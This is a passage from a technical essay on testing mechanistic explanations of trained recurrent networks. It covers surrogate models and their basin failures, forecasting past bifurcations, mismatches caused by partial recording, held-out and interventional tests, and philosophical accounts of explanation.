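They also tested it on the Duffing system, which behaves like a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys. They trained a piecewise-linear network, a reservoir computer (a fixed random network with a trained readout) and a neural ODE (a network that outputs the system's velocity) on four trajectories from one valley, 50 times each. The models reproduced the training trajectories, but all three kinds failed in the other valley. Adding more data from one valley made no difference, but all three kinds learned both valleys when the training data covered both.

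Prior knowledge can solve the problem. If we know that the velocity in the example above is a single cubic polynomial, its values on the right-hand side determine those on the left. Göring and colleagues proved that one trajectory is generally enough for methods that choose terms from a list, provided that the list contains the right terms and the trajectory doesn't itself satisfy an equation in those terms. On the circle x² + y² = 1, for instance, adding any multiple of x² + y² − 1 to the velocity doesn't change its values on the circle. The method also failed on the Duffing system when the cubic term was missing from the list. Nobody has a short list that is known to be complete for a brain or a trained network.

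Flexible models can even lose a basin they have learned. Göring and colleagues took 20 models that reproduced both valleys and retrained them on one. Errors in the other valley rose about 20-fold, while errors in the retrained valley hardly changed. They also surveyed 59 papers in the field and found few tests on systems with several attractors.

A linearized account can miss a basin too, but because the weights define F at every state, another fixed-point search from new starting states may find it. A surrogate cannot recover a missing basin without new recordings. For a flip-flop network these are easy to get, since ordinary pulses visit every memory. But full-size pulses may leave few recorded states near the boundaries between basins, so a surrogate could reproduce all eight memories and still be wrong about which half-size pulses flip them.

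### Forecasting past a bifurcation

A surrogate for a network under one context cue has a similar problem with other cues. One remedy is to fit many conditions together. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, studied models whose parameters all depend on a feature l:

θ = θ₀ + l·θ₁

Training estimates θ₀ and θ₁, which all conditions share, and a value of l for each condition. To forecast a new condition, one extrapolates l and runs the model with that value.

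Earlier models of this kind often failed beyond a bifurcation. In the equation dz/dt = −l·w·z + l·h, the feature l scales both the decay rate and the constant term, so the fixed point stays at h/w as l changes. In real systems, fixed points and time constants can change independently. Trede and colleagues therefore gave the model one feature for the parameters that affect the Jacobian and another for those that only shift the velocity. They also penalized models in which the first feature changed many entries of the Jacobian, because small errors in those entries grow with distance from the training range.

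Linear extrapolation can also fail in a model that works in discrete steps, because a variable that decays at rate p shrinks by a factor of e^(−p) per step, which is not linear in p. A straight line through the factors at p = 0.1 and p = 0.3 gives −1.06 at p = 2.5, which would make the variable oscillate with growing amplitude, while the true factor is 0.08. Trede and colleagues derived an estimate of how far one can extrapolate before this error exceeds a chosen tolerance.

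They tested the changes on two systems:

| System | Training conditions | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-63, a model of convection | 16 values of ρ from 5 to 22.5, all with stable fixed points | 30 values up to 35, with chaos above about 24 |
| Selkov, a model of a chemical oscillation | 15 values of b from 0.8 to 1.1, all with a stable fixed point | 15 values from 0.3 to 0.8, most of them with a limit cycle |

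On the Selkov system, models with separate features predicted both the start of the oscillation and its disappearance at lower b. According to the system's equations, the fixed point loses stability at b = 0.79, just outside the training range, and regains it at b = 0.42. The disappearance is harder to predict. At b = 0.8 the real part of the leading eigenvalues is already −0.005, so extending the trend in the training data would predict the loss of stability but not its return.

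On the Lorenz system, the best results needed the penalty as well as separate features. With the penalty, a piecewise-linear model reproduced the chaotic attractor at ρ = 29, whereas the model without it settled to a fixed point. These results are forecasts of behaviour absent from training, but only for systems of two or three variables.

The method assumes that the control parameter multiplies a fixed term in the equations. A context cue satisfies this assumption in a continuous-time network whose state is each unit's total input, because the cue only adds a constant. The method might therefore suit mixed cues, but Trede and colleagues did not test it on task-trained networks.

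### Recording only some of the units

A surrogate fitted to data from every relevant condition can still have the wrong mechanism if the recordings leave out some units. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, built two linear networks that add up an input over time, one with a line attractor and the other with a chain like those of Qian and Pehlevan, with extra connections from every pattern of activity to the last.

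A linear model with five hidden variables was fitted to recordings of 5% of the neurons in each of the two networks. Both fits matched the recorded activity extremely well, and both contained a line attractor. In each fitted model, the slowest mode lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest, although all the modes in the real chain have the same time constant.

Five variables cannot form a long chain, so the fitted model can only produce a long memory with an eigenvalue close to 1. Qian and colleagues also derived what regression finds when independent noise drives every neuron. In the simplest case, we record only the last neuron of a plain chain. Its input comes from neurons outside the recording, and the best available predictor of that input is the neuron's own activity. Regression therefore assigns it a connection to itself:

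| Neurons in the chain | Fitted self-connection | Fitted time constant | True time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 11.3 | 1 |

The fitted model reproduces the variance of the recorded neuron exactly, but it mispredicts how that neuron responds to direct stimulation. Three time constants after the stimulation, 5% of the disturbance remains in the real chain of 100 neurons, while the model predicts 77%.

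Qian and colleagues proved that this overestimate cannot occur in networks with symmetric weights, and that regression recovers a nearly perfect line attractor from a small sample of neurons. So when a surrogate has a line attractor, the network itself may have one too, or it may be a chain. In nonlinear networks, four fitting methods also produced attractors that did not match the network's own, including limit cycles that did not exist. Adding hidden units to represent the missing neurons did not remove the problem.

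Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network, but keeping only the most active directions, as Huang and colleagues did, could cause the same error.

### What a surrogate leaves out

Surrogates are still a strong choice when forecasting is the only goal. Fitting them doesn't require the network's weights, and it can reduce their error over the whole range of recorded states. The linear sentiment model trained directly on reviews and the polynomial models of Marraffa and colleagues both did well. Neither case directly compares a surrogate's forecasts of a network's states with forecasts from the same network's Jacobians, so the surrogates' advantage is plausible but not well measured.

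A model fitted to a network's activity cannot be used to reason about parts of the network. In a model with hidden variables, any invertible change of coordinates gives a different matrix A with the same eigenvalues and forecasts, so an individual entry of A does not describe a connection.

Even when every unit is recorded, a model fitted to the activity can wrongly predict the effect of silencing a unit. Suppose that units P and Q always have equal activity in the recordings, and that only P drives a third unit, R, with a weight of 1. Regression cannot separate P from Q, and the minimum-norm least-squares solution gives each a weight of 0.5. The fitted model predicts R perfectly as long as P and Q stay equal. But it also predicts that silencing either unit will halve R's input, whereas the network's actual weights show that silencing P removes the input completely and silencing Q has no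 effect.

Recovering the hidden variables correctly is also not enough to show that a model's equations are right. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) trained models on current and voltage from the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic description of a nerve impulse, and found that errors in the recovered states can partly cancel errors in how those states change. A small total error therefore does not establish that the equations are right.

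Knowing some of the wiring can improve a fitted model's predictions. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) compared models fitted to a simulated zebrafish brain whose circuit was known. In an unconstrained model, one population's activity depended largely on connections within that population, but in the simulated brain it depended on input from another population. After a strong disturbance, this model oscillated and decayed at the wrong rate. A second model was constrained by a map of which connections between the populations existed, but not their strengths. Its fitted connections had the correct signs and relative sizes, and its response to the disturbance closely matched the simulated brain's.

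## Which held-out predictions support a causal explanation

A correct prediction of a network's response to a new input supports a particular mechanism only if some other plausible mechanism would have led to a different prediction. If two accounts of the network both predict its responses correctly, those predictions give us no reason to prefer one account over the other, however many there are.

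### Three grades of held-out test

The easiest held-out test uses new samples from the training distribution. It can show that the linear systems are too inaccurate to follow the network, or that a surrogate fits only the runs used to build it. But the network was trained to produce the right outputs on such inputs, so any mechanism that performs the task well will produce nearly the same outputs.

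A harder test uses inputs from outside the training distribution, such as larger pulses or longer trials. Training did not directly specify the network's responses to these inputs, so an explanation has more chances to fail. Networks with rival mechanisms can still respond alike, as most of Qian and Pehlevan's networks did on longer and noisier flip-flop trials.

The most informative test uses inputs for which rival mechanisms lead to different predictions. On any other input, the predictions are either all right or all wrong, so the result can't distinguish between the mechanisms.

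An input that distinguishes two mechanisms can be close to the training data, because mechanisms that produce the same output on an ordinary trial may still have different hidden states. In ordinary networks trained on context-dependent integration, Qian and Pehlevan could read the context accurately from the activity with a linear decoder. In the first of their networks trained to be dissimilar, they needed a nonlinear decoder to reach about the same accuracy. Predicting the hidden state can therefore distinguish mechanisms on inputs where their outputs are the same.

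| Published test | Grade | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear systems followed the moving-average network after a random pulse (Sussillo and Barak) | Fresh samples | Linear systems too inaccurate to follow the network |
| A linear formula forecast the next state at each word of test reviews (Maheswaranathan and colleagues) | Fresh samples | The same |
| Flip-flop trials became longer and noisier (Qian and Pehlevan) | Outside training | Little, since most networks performed alike |
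| Brief motion and colour pulses arrived in both contexts (Mante and colleagues) | Dividing | Filtering out the irrelevant input before it reaches the line attractor |
| Intervals became much longer than in training (Turner and colleagues) | Dividing | Either one shared path for both intervals or two separate paths |

Turner and colleagues discovered how their networks differed by running them on the longer intervals, so the test helped identify the mechanisms but did not check a prediction made beforehand. On another of their tasks, judging which of two intervals is longer, they found the link between a network's activity in training and its behaviour outside training less clear.

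A test that distinguishes between solutions also requires a rival solution, and training more networks may not produce one. Qian and Pehlevan cite a study in which a large population of networks trained on one context-dependent task covered only one corner of the range of solutions compatible with brain recordings. Researchers may have to build the rival by hand or penalize similarity between networks during training.

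### The task rule as a baseline

You can predict a flip-flop network's output without examining the network, by remembering the sign of the last pulse on each channel. If the network is right 99% of the time, this prediction matches its output 99% of the time, so no explanation of the mechanism can do much better on ordinary trials.

Sussillo and Barak's moving-average network does its task almost perfectly, so averaging the last two pulses predicts its output far better than their linear systems do. Getting the output right therefore can't be what makes the linear systems evidence about the mechanism. They are still useful because they describe how the hidden state moves, which the averaging rule leaves out.

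Predictions about a network's errors are the most informative test of a causal explanation. The task rule always gives the correct answer, so it can't predict when a network will forget, which way a stored angle will drift, which weak pulse will flip a memory, or when a network will answer twice.

Take the leaky integrator described earlier, whose slow eigenvalue is 0.99 and whose readout compensates for the leak over 50 steps. Suppose that a researcher slightly misestimates the eigenvalue as 0.9905. With a constant input of 1, the forecasts are:

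| Steps | Network's output | Task rule | Slightly wrong account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49.0 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 500 | 123 | 500 | 129 |

At 50 steps, the account predicts only slightly better than the task rule. At 500 steps, it is off by 6, compared with 377 for the rule. A researcher who tested both only at 50 steps might reasonably doubt that the leak mattered.

A held-out prediction should specify the direction, size or timing of the error, not just that performance will get worse, because almost any mechanism does worse with more noise or a longer delay. If an explanation predicts an error, a correct answer from the network can refute it.

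No exact rule determines a review's sentiment, but the labels can serve the same purpose. The GRU and the best augmented model of Maheswaranathan and Sussillo were almost equally accurate on Yelp reviews, but their answers could differ on as few as 0.2% of the reviews, if they shared nearly all their mistakes, or as many as 8.5%, if they shared none. One would have to count how many of the GRU's mistakes the augmented model reproduces to find out whether it captures what the GRU does.

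### Explaining the errors of very small networks

In *AlgZoo* (2026), the Alignment Research Center trained small recurrent networks to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. It judges an explanation by how well it can be used to estimate the network's accuracy, so the explanation has to account for the network's errors. The estimate has to follow from the network's structure, without running the network on examples and counting its mistakes.

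The smallest network has two hidden units, ten parameters and sequences of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. The second-largest number is then just the smaller one. ARC showed that the network's decision depends on the sign of

a₀·x₀ − a₁·x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and change from one region of the input plane to another. A perfect network could use equal coefficients everywhere. In the two regions where the trained network makes mistakes, they differ by about 1 part in 2,048. If a₁ is the larger one, the network gets x₀ = 1.0002 and x₁ = 1 the wrong way round.

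The mistakes therefore lie in two thin wedges beside the line x₀ = x₁. Each wedge spans about 1/4,096 radians, so together they cover about 1/2,048 radians of the full 2π around the origin. ARC draws the numbers from a distribution that is equally dense in every direction, so the predicted error rate is about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate, and estimating it from examples would have taken tens of thousands of them. ARC also used the explanation to repair the network by writing down weights that make the coefficients equal, and the resulting network is always right.

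ARC also has a stricter measure, called surprise accounting. Each yes-or-no check that could have gone either way adds one bit of surprise. For the ten-parameter network, ARC counted 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing coefficients in four regions, and about 22 for finding them nearly equal in the other two. An explanation is complete if its total surprise, including any left in the accuracy, is no more than the number of bits of optimization that training used to select the network. ARC considers it plausible that the total of 40 bits meets this standard.

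The next network has 32 parameters and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region, and its estimate was about as efficient as sampling. The largest of the three networks has 16 hidden units and 432 parameters, and is right 95.3% of the time on sequences of ten numbers. ARC found that one of its units tracks the largest number seen up to the previous step, another tracks how much the newest number raised that maximum, and others track the maximum with one number left out. Using this idea, ARC built a network of 22 hidden units by hand that is right 99% of the time.

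But ARC does not claim to have explained the 432-parameter network. Most of the other 11 units have dense connections that make them hard to analyze this way, and the approximations add further errors. ARC has a good idea of how a network could solve the task and how part of this one does, but cannot yet derive why the network fails on 4.7% of sequences. A qualitative account of a much larger network's fixed points could easily leave that network's errors unexplained too.

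Accuracy is also a single number, so an estimate may match it by luck. ARC therefore recommends testing the estimation method on many copies of a network, each with noise added to its weights. Even this test might not distinguish two mechanisms with the same overall accuracy. A better test of the mechanism would be to estimate the error rate separately for different kinds of sequence, such as those whose two largest numbers are nearly equal.

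### A test protocol

These considerations suggest the following procedure:

1. Freeze the account. Fix the points, the Jacobians and the rule for choosing between them before running the network on any test input. A new steady input may require a new search for fixed points, but this should come before anyone sees the response.
2. State where linearization should hold. Compare the linear and quadratic terms along the forecast path and mark where the linear term stops dominating.
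3. Prepare the competing forecasts. These should come from the task rule, a surrogate fitted to ordinary trials, and at least one rival mechanism that performs the task about equally well.
4. Choose inputs on which the forecasts disagree.
5. Forecast the hidden states as well as the outputs, without correcting the forecast along the way.
6. Run the network and report every result, including failures, separately for inputs inside and outside the stated range.

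Freezing the account before testing matters because linearization leaves a researcher many choices. In the earlier calculation with two weak pulses, forecasts of the critical gap ranged from 0.20 to 0.90, depending on the method. Someone who chose a method after seeing the true value, 0.54, could report a forecast of 0.53 and make linearization look very accurate.

A prediction that fails outside the stated range shows that the linear approximation has limited use there, but a failure inside the range suggests that the explanation is wrong about something. Reporting only an average over inputs inside and outside the range would hide this difference.

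### Two closely spaced pulses

If a flip-flop channel stores −1, a negative pulse should change nothing. If an equally large positive pulse follows, the network should always end up storing +1 under the task rule.

If every pulse pushes the state by the same amount, the negative pulse moves the state further from the boundary between the two memories. If the positive pulse arrives before the state has returned, it may be too weak to carry the state across. In a gated mechanism, by contrast, a pulse that repeats the stored sign has no effect. The networks that Smith and colleagues trained alongside their own linearizations came close to this gated mechanism. Both mechanisms give the correct answer when the pulses are well separated.

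The earlier equation dx/dt = x − x³, with its boundary at 0, can represent a network of the first kind. If each pulse adds or subtracts 1.2, a negative pulse moves the state from −1 to −2.2, and a later positive pulse flips the memory only if the state has risen above −1.2 by the time it arrives.

At displacement d from the attractor at −1, the velocity is

−2d + 3d² − d³

The linear term exceeds the quadratic term only if the displacement d satisfies |d| < 2/3. The negative pulse produces a displacement of −1.2, so the linear forecast starts outside this range. The researcher should state this before the test.

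Linearizing at −1 makes the displacement shrink as 1.2·e^(−2T). It falls to 0.2 after ½·ln 6 = 0.90 time units, so the linear forecast is that the network will fail at any shorter gap. The true critical gap is 0.48. The researcher can predict the direction of this error because the velocity curve bends upwards here, above its tangent, which makes the state return sooner than the linear forecast. The frozen account therefore supports a firm forecast that the network will answer correctly at gaps longer than 0.90, and a rougher one that it will fail at very short gaps.

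A surrogate can do better. Ordinary trials include negative pulses that arrive when the network already stores −1, so a surrogate can learn the whole return path from recordings. If it also learns that a pulse adds 1.2, it gives the correct critical gap. The table gives the final memory for three gaps:

| Gap | Task rule | Linearized at −1 | Good surrogate | Gated rival | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
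| 0.3 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 0.7 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2.0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Every account would succeed in a test at a gap of 2.0. The result at 0.3 counts against the gated mechanism, and the linear account's failure at 0.7 also belongs in the report. None of these results favours the account derived from the network over the surrogate.

The hidden state is more informative at 0.7. Without the earlier negative pulse, the state would be at 0.2 immediately after the positive pulse and would take 1.0 time units to reach 0.5. With it, the state is at 0.085 and takes 1.9. The gated mechanism predicts no such delay, so the two mechanisms predict different hidden states even though both end with the right answer.

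For a trained flip-flop network, the researcher would replace this equation with the network's own memories, saddles and Jacobians. A gap between pulses is useful only if some of the first pulse's displacement remains when the second arrives. The slowest modes at the memory give a first estimate of the longest useful gap.

### Changing the input and changing the hidden state

Even the most accurate forecast may not explain anything. In *Explanation*, Woodward discusses a flagpole whose height we can calculate from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, although the shadow does not explain the height. Likewise, a barometer reading can help predict a storm without causing it, because atmospheric pressure affects both.

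The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes Woodward's theory of causal explanation, which is based on interventions. An intervention changes a factor C in such a way that any resulting change in an outcome E must come through C. C is a cause of E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. A good explanation lets us work out how the outcome would have differed if the factors cited had been different.

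Changing a network's input is a clean intervention on the input because the experimenter chooses it, nothing inside the network affects it, and the weights and starting state can stay the same. Any difference in the output must therefore come from the input. But an input can alter hundreds of units at once, and we can't tell from the output alone which of these changes caused the difference.

In the two-pulse example, the failures could instead come from a separate timer unit that blocks all pulses for 0.48 time units after the previous one. This would give the same final answer at every gap as the leftover displacement does. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could send the negative pulse, wait 0.3 time units, and reset the memory's state to −1 without changing the timer. The positive pulse should now flip the memory if the displacement caused the failure, but should still fail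 if the timer caused it.

The reverse experiment moves the state to −1.33, its value 0.3 time units after a negative pulse, without sending that pulse. The displacement explanation predicts a failure, while the timer explanation predicts a flip.

Removing the modifier directions from the sentiment network was an intervention of this kind. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also found a smaller piece of evidence linking hidden states to particular words. Their network changed its response to "stars" mainly along the faster of the two modifier directions. They reasoned that words that commonly alter the meaning of "stars" should push the state in that direction, and "zero" and "five" did. Two words are a small test, but the prediction could easily have failed.

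Deleting or shifting part of a hidden state may put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use, and its response there may be weak evidence of how it normally works. One remedy is to copy the replacement value from another run. Causal abstraction, a framework developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, uses such swaps to test whether a network implements a simpler algorithm.

Suppose a network is thought to store a running total as its position along a line attractor. Halfway through one trial the total is 3, and halfway through another it is −2. The inputs in the second half of the first trial add up to 1, so the network should normally output 4 on that trial. If we replace its halfway position along the line with the one from the other trial, it should output −1 instead. Repeating this for many pairs of trials tests whether the position along the line does what the running total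 does in the simple algorithm.

More than one causal explanation can pass the same test. Suppose that units P and Q both store the last pulse as +1 or −1, and that the output is the sign of P + Q. If either unit is silenced, the other still produces the correct output on every trial. "P alone stores the memory" and "Q alone stores the memory" would therefore both pass a test of whether the named unit is sufficient, but both are wrong about the intact network. If P were the only store, reversing its value would reverse the output, but it makes P + Q zero instead. Reversing the values of both units reverses the output.

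Some alternative explanations are harmless because they describe the same mechanism. For example, one person may describe units P and Q as two copies of a bit, while another describes a single bit stored along the direction P + Q. These descriptions are equivalent if they lead to the same forecast for every change to either unit. Alternatives are a serious problem when they pass every test so far but lead to different forecasts for a change that nobody has tried.

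Researchers also need to limit how they match network states to the parts of an algorithm. If they have enough freedom to choose the match afterwards, they could make very different algorithms appear to fit. A linearized account restricts this freedom because the weights determine the left eigenvectors, which determine how units match to modes.

### Whether a model's parts must match the mechanism's

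Philosophers of neuroscience disagree about how closely an explanatory model must match the system it describes. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto those of the underlying mechanism. *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (Ross, 2015) describes their condition as requiring that the model's variables correspond to the mechanism's parts, activities, properties or organization, and that the dependencies between these variables correspond to causal relations between the parts. On this view, a model that fails the condition may still describe or predict the phenomenon, but it doesn't explain it.

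Chemero and Silberstein (2008) set a less demanding standard in *After the Philosophy of Mind*. In a passage that Ross quotes, they hold that a model is a sufficient explanation if it accurately describes what we observe and predicts what would have happened in different circumstances. By this standard, whether a surrogate explains a network depends on which circumstances count. The good surrogate in the two-pulse example predicts perfectly when the gap changes, but it may fail if someone silences a unit.

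Ross also rejects Kaplan and Craver's condition as a general requirement, but thinks earlier defences of dynamical explanation relied too much on predictive success. Her example is a type of nerve cell whose firing rate rises smoothly from near zero as the input current increases. These cells occur in animals as different as crabs and rats, and vary widely in their ion channels. A list of one cell's channels could explain how that cell fires, but not why such different cells behave the same way.

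The explanation that Ross defends uses a theorem of Ermentrout and Kopell. It shows that mathematical models of all these cells, provided they start firing through the same kind of bifurcation, reduce to a single equation:

θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)·r

Here θ is the cell's position in its firing cycle and r represents the input. Substituting x = tan(θ/2) turns this equation into x′ = x² + r, which was used earlier for a network that waits by passing a slow point. For positive r, one cycle takes π/√r, so the firing rate is √r/π and rises smoothly from zero as r increases. Neither variable corresponds to a part of the cell. Ross nevertheless argues that the equation and the method of reducing the detailed models to it together explain the shared behaviour, while the equation alone might only describe it.

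The two sides partly answer different questions. Kaplan and Craver's condition seems right for explaining why a particular network fails after a negative pulse, because the answer depends on that network's boundaries and time constants. Ross's argument suits the question of why LSTMs, GRUs and networks without gates often develop similar line attractors. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* documents this similarity, but a full explanation of Ross's kind would also have to show why the architectural differences don't matter.

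Others see less conflict between the approaches. *Moving parts* argues that dynamical models are explanatory when researchers use them to show how a mechanism's activities unfold over time. Siegel and Craver (2023) warn against treating mechanistic and interventionist theories as rivals.

A linearized account fits the mechanistic condition fairly well. The strength of each mode is a weighted sum of unit activities, and its eigenvalue comes from the network's weights. However, this is true of all 1,000 modes of a 1,000-unit network, most of which may have no effect on the answer. This mapping from modes to units and weights shows that the modes are real properties of the network, but only interventions can show which of them affect its answer. If the network is itself a model of a brain, explaining the brain also requires a mapping from the network to the brain, which even a perfect explanation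 of the network does not provide.

Linearization can explain a network's behavior even though it is accurate only within a limited range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Hooke's law, under which a spring's force is proportional to how far it is stretched. The law fails if the spring breaks, but it correctly predicts the effects of moderate stretching and provides causal information within that range. A Jacobian also provides causal information only within its range, so under the protocol, researchers must state that range in advance.

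On Woodward's view, an explanation is deeper if it lets us work out the effects of more kinds of change. Galileo's law gives the speed of a body falling near the Earth's surface, but Newton's theory also shows how that speed would differ if the Earth had another mass. Similarly, Jacobians at a trained context cue give the effects of small pulses under that cue. Recomputing the fixed points from the weights also shows how those effects would change under a different cue, so it explains the same response more deeply.

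Finding the same mechanism in other networks does not add this kind of depth. The encyclopedia gives the example of a neural circuit found in only one kind of animal. If we found the circuit in other animals, we would learn nothing more about what the original circuit's behaviour depends on. Similarly, finding line attractors in 40 more networks would strengthen the case that there is a shared pattern to explain, but it would not help explain why one network forgets after 500 steps.
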